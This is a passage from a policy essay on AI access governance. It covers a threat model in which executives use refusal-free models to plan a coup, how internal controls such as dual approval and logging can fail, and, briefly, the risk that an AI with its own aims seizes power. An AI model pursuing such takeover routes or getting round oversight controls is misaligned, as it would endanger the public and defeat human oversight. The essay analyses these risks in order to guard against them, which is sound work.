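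2. The company withholds dangerous abilities from the public, and later from most of its staff, for good safety reasons.
3. Its executives demand an exception for themselves to work faster, or a head of state demands one on grounds of national security.
4. AI replaces many of the researchers, so fewer people see what the leaders are doing.
5. The leaders use the model to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design weapons, without needing many human helpers who might report them.

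Safety restrictions add to the danger in the second step, because each time a group loses access, fewer people hold the advantage. A company can therefore be right to keep a model from criminals and still create a different risk by letting its chief executive use it unsupervised.

Forethought describes AI far beyond the systems of 2025, which could outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. In late 2026, several companies have strong models and open-weight models are only months behind, so no company seems to have the lasting lead that the argument requires. But outsiders can't see the models that companies keep for themselves, and a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up research. The argument gives companies a good reason to set up controls early, but it doesn't show that today's Mythos users could stage a coup.

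### Wider release or tighter internal control?

Releasing a refusal-free model to everyone could reduce the danger from a company's leaders, who would no longer have exclusive access to it, but it could increase the danger from everyone else by making smaller attacks easier. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once strong hacking abilities spread, a small group could disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. That might help its members take power without overwhelming force.

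Public access also doesn't give people equal power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. A citizen running one copy on a rented computer could hardly restrain an executive who controls a million. Public access would still let researchers and journalists study what a model can do.

Forethought therefore recommends different treatment for different AI abilities. It would make help with general strategy widely available, because many people can use it and no small group should have a large advantage. It would give hacking abilities to defenders of critical systems first, with several parties supervising their use. It would restrict military abilities and have several government bodies oversee them.

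A company could require its leaders to get other people's approval before using a model without refusals, and could log and later review everything they do with it. Forethought wants these controls to work even against senior executives, and proposes that a team of testers regularly try to get unauthorised access. Some companies might not train such models at all, although evaluators need them for their tests.

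Requiring a second approval helps only if the second person is independent. If two reviewers each wrongly approve one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one in 100. But if both fear losing their jobs for refusing the chief executive, they might approve nearly every request the executive makes. For the most dangerous models, at least one reviewer should therefore work for a different employer.

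Internal controls have other gaps. Technical staff often retrain models for research, and Forethought acknowledges that almost any such training could create a version that ignores the original rules. Leaders who wanted to seize power could also abolish the controls. Forethought hopes that contracts and government oversight would be harder for them to remove, and that clear obstacles would discourage them from trying.

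Another risk, raised in a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, is that if someone relies on AI to seize power, a system with its own aims might take it instead. That person has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. This strengthens the case against giving leaders unsupervised access, even those with good intentions.

Tighter internal controls that involve outsiders address the worry about concentrated power better than releasing refusal-free models to everyone. They restrain the few people who could misuse a large advantage, without helping criminals. But they work only if outsiders learn about the model in time. Forethought wants companies to disclose the abilities of their internal models to employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties.

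### Six ways to decide

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company, at its own discretion | It knows the model and can act quickly | It can favour partners without explaining why |
| The company, using published criteria and hearing appeals | Applicants can prepare and contest mistakes | It reviews its own decisions unless an outsider hears the appeals |
| An independent verifier | It has no model to sell and could serve several companies | It may want to please the companies that pay it |
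| A government licensing body | It can use secret intelligence and bind every company in the country | Officials can reward friends or punish critics |
| Several allied governments, by agreement | Foreign defenders and testers can rely on access | Countries outside the agreement may get nothing |
| Nobody, once a developer publishes the weights | No official or company can turn away a legitimate user | Nobody can turn away a criminal either |

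A company's decision to restrict a user can be hard to challenge, even through an appeal process, because the user may not know they have been restricted. When Fable 5 launched, users saw a notice whenever a safeguard sent their request to a weaker model, except when they were suspected of trying to copy Fable 5. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

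RUSI asks who sets the tiers in any tiered system, by what standards, and what people can do if they are denied access. Published criteria would answer the first two questions. For the third, a company could let an outside panel hear a sample of appeals in confidence and publish how often the panel disagreed with the company. This would cost little compared with running the model, and it would show whether small organisations or foreign applicants fare worse for no good reason.

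An independent verifier could save applicants from proving the same facts to every company. For instance, a professional body could check a penetration tester's identity and record once, and Anthropic and OpenAI could both accept the result. But the verifier would need enough information to do its job. RUSI found that even organisations that test models' safety have no agreed definition of adequate access. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to provide "appropriate access" without defining it.

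At least one company that government licensing would restrict supports it. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, and that the process should include protection against political favouritism. Anthropic later called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to set the standards and procedure. Large companies can afford lawyers to handle licensing, so a licensing law might protect them from smaller competitors unless it covers only the most dangerous models.

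These options can work together if each body decides what it knows best. A government with technical staff could decide how dangerous a model must be to need controls, a verifier could check applicants, and the company could run the service and watch for misuse. A court or independent panel could hear complaints about all three. The government would then not need to approve each customer, as it did with GPT-5.6, and the company would no longer make the final decision on whom to trust.

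### Allies and open weights

Allied governments learned in June that their organisations could lose an American model overnight. In September, Anthropic reportedly did not let Britain's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which relies on the Financial Times, describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. In June, the company had cited the institute's work as evidence that Fable 5 was safe.

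Excluding AISI from testing before release matters because a tester who finds a problem then can still get the company to fix it. AISI is also one of the few skilled evaluators outside the US government's control, so excluding it makes the claims of both Anthropic and American officials harder to check.

An access agreement could guarantee allied institutes a chance to test new models, give foreign hospitals and utilities a way to apply for access, and require notice before anyone cuts them off. It would have to bind the US government as well as the companies, because a promise from Anthropic couldn't have kept Mythos 5 running abroad in June. Forethought suggests going further and having countries share decisions, and mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent.

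Countries not covered by any agreement may prefer models they can run themselves. RUSI cites Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia as examples, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A ministry with its own copy of a model doesn't need approval from Anthropic or the US government to examine its tax software, but it still depends on a developer to publish the next version.

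The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that governments should support open models and spend more on repairing systems, because restricting access concentrates power and works only briefly. But it accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Open weights give people an alternative when a company or government treats them unfairly, and having that alternative may also push companies to treat applicants better. Someone still has to decide who should get the newest models in the months before an open one catches up, when access is most valuable to both defenders and attackers.
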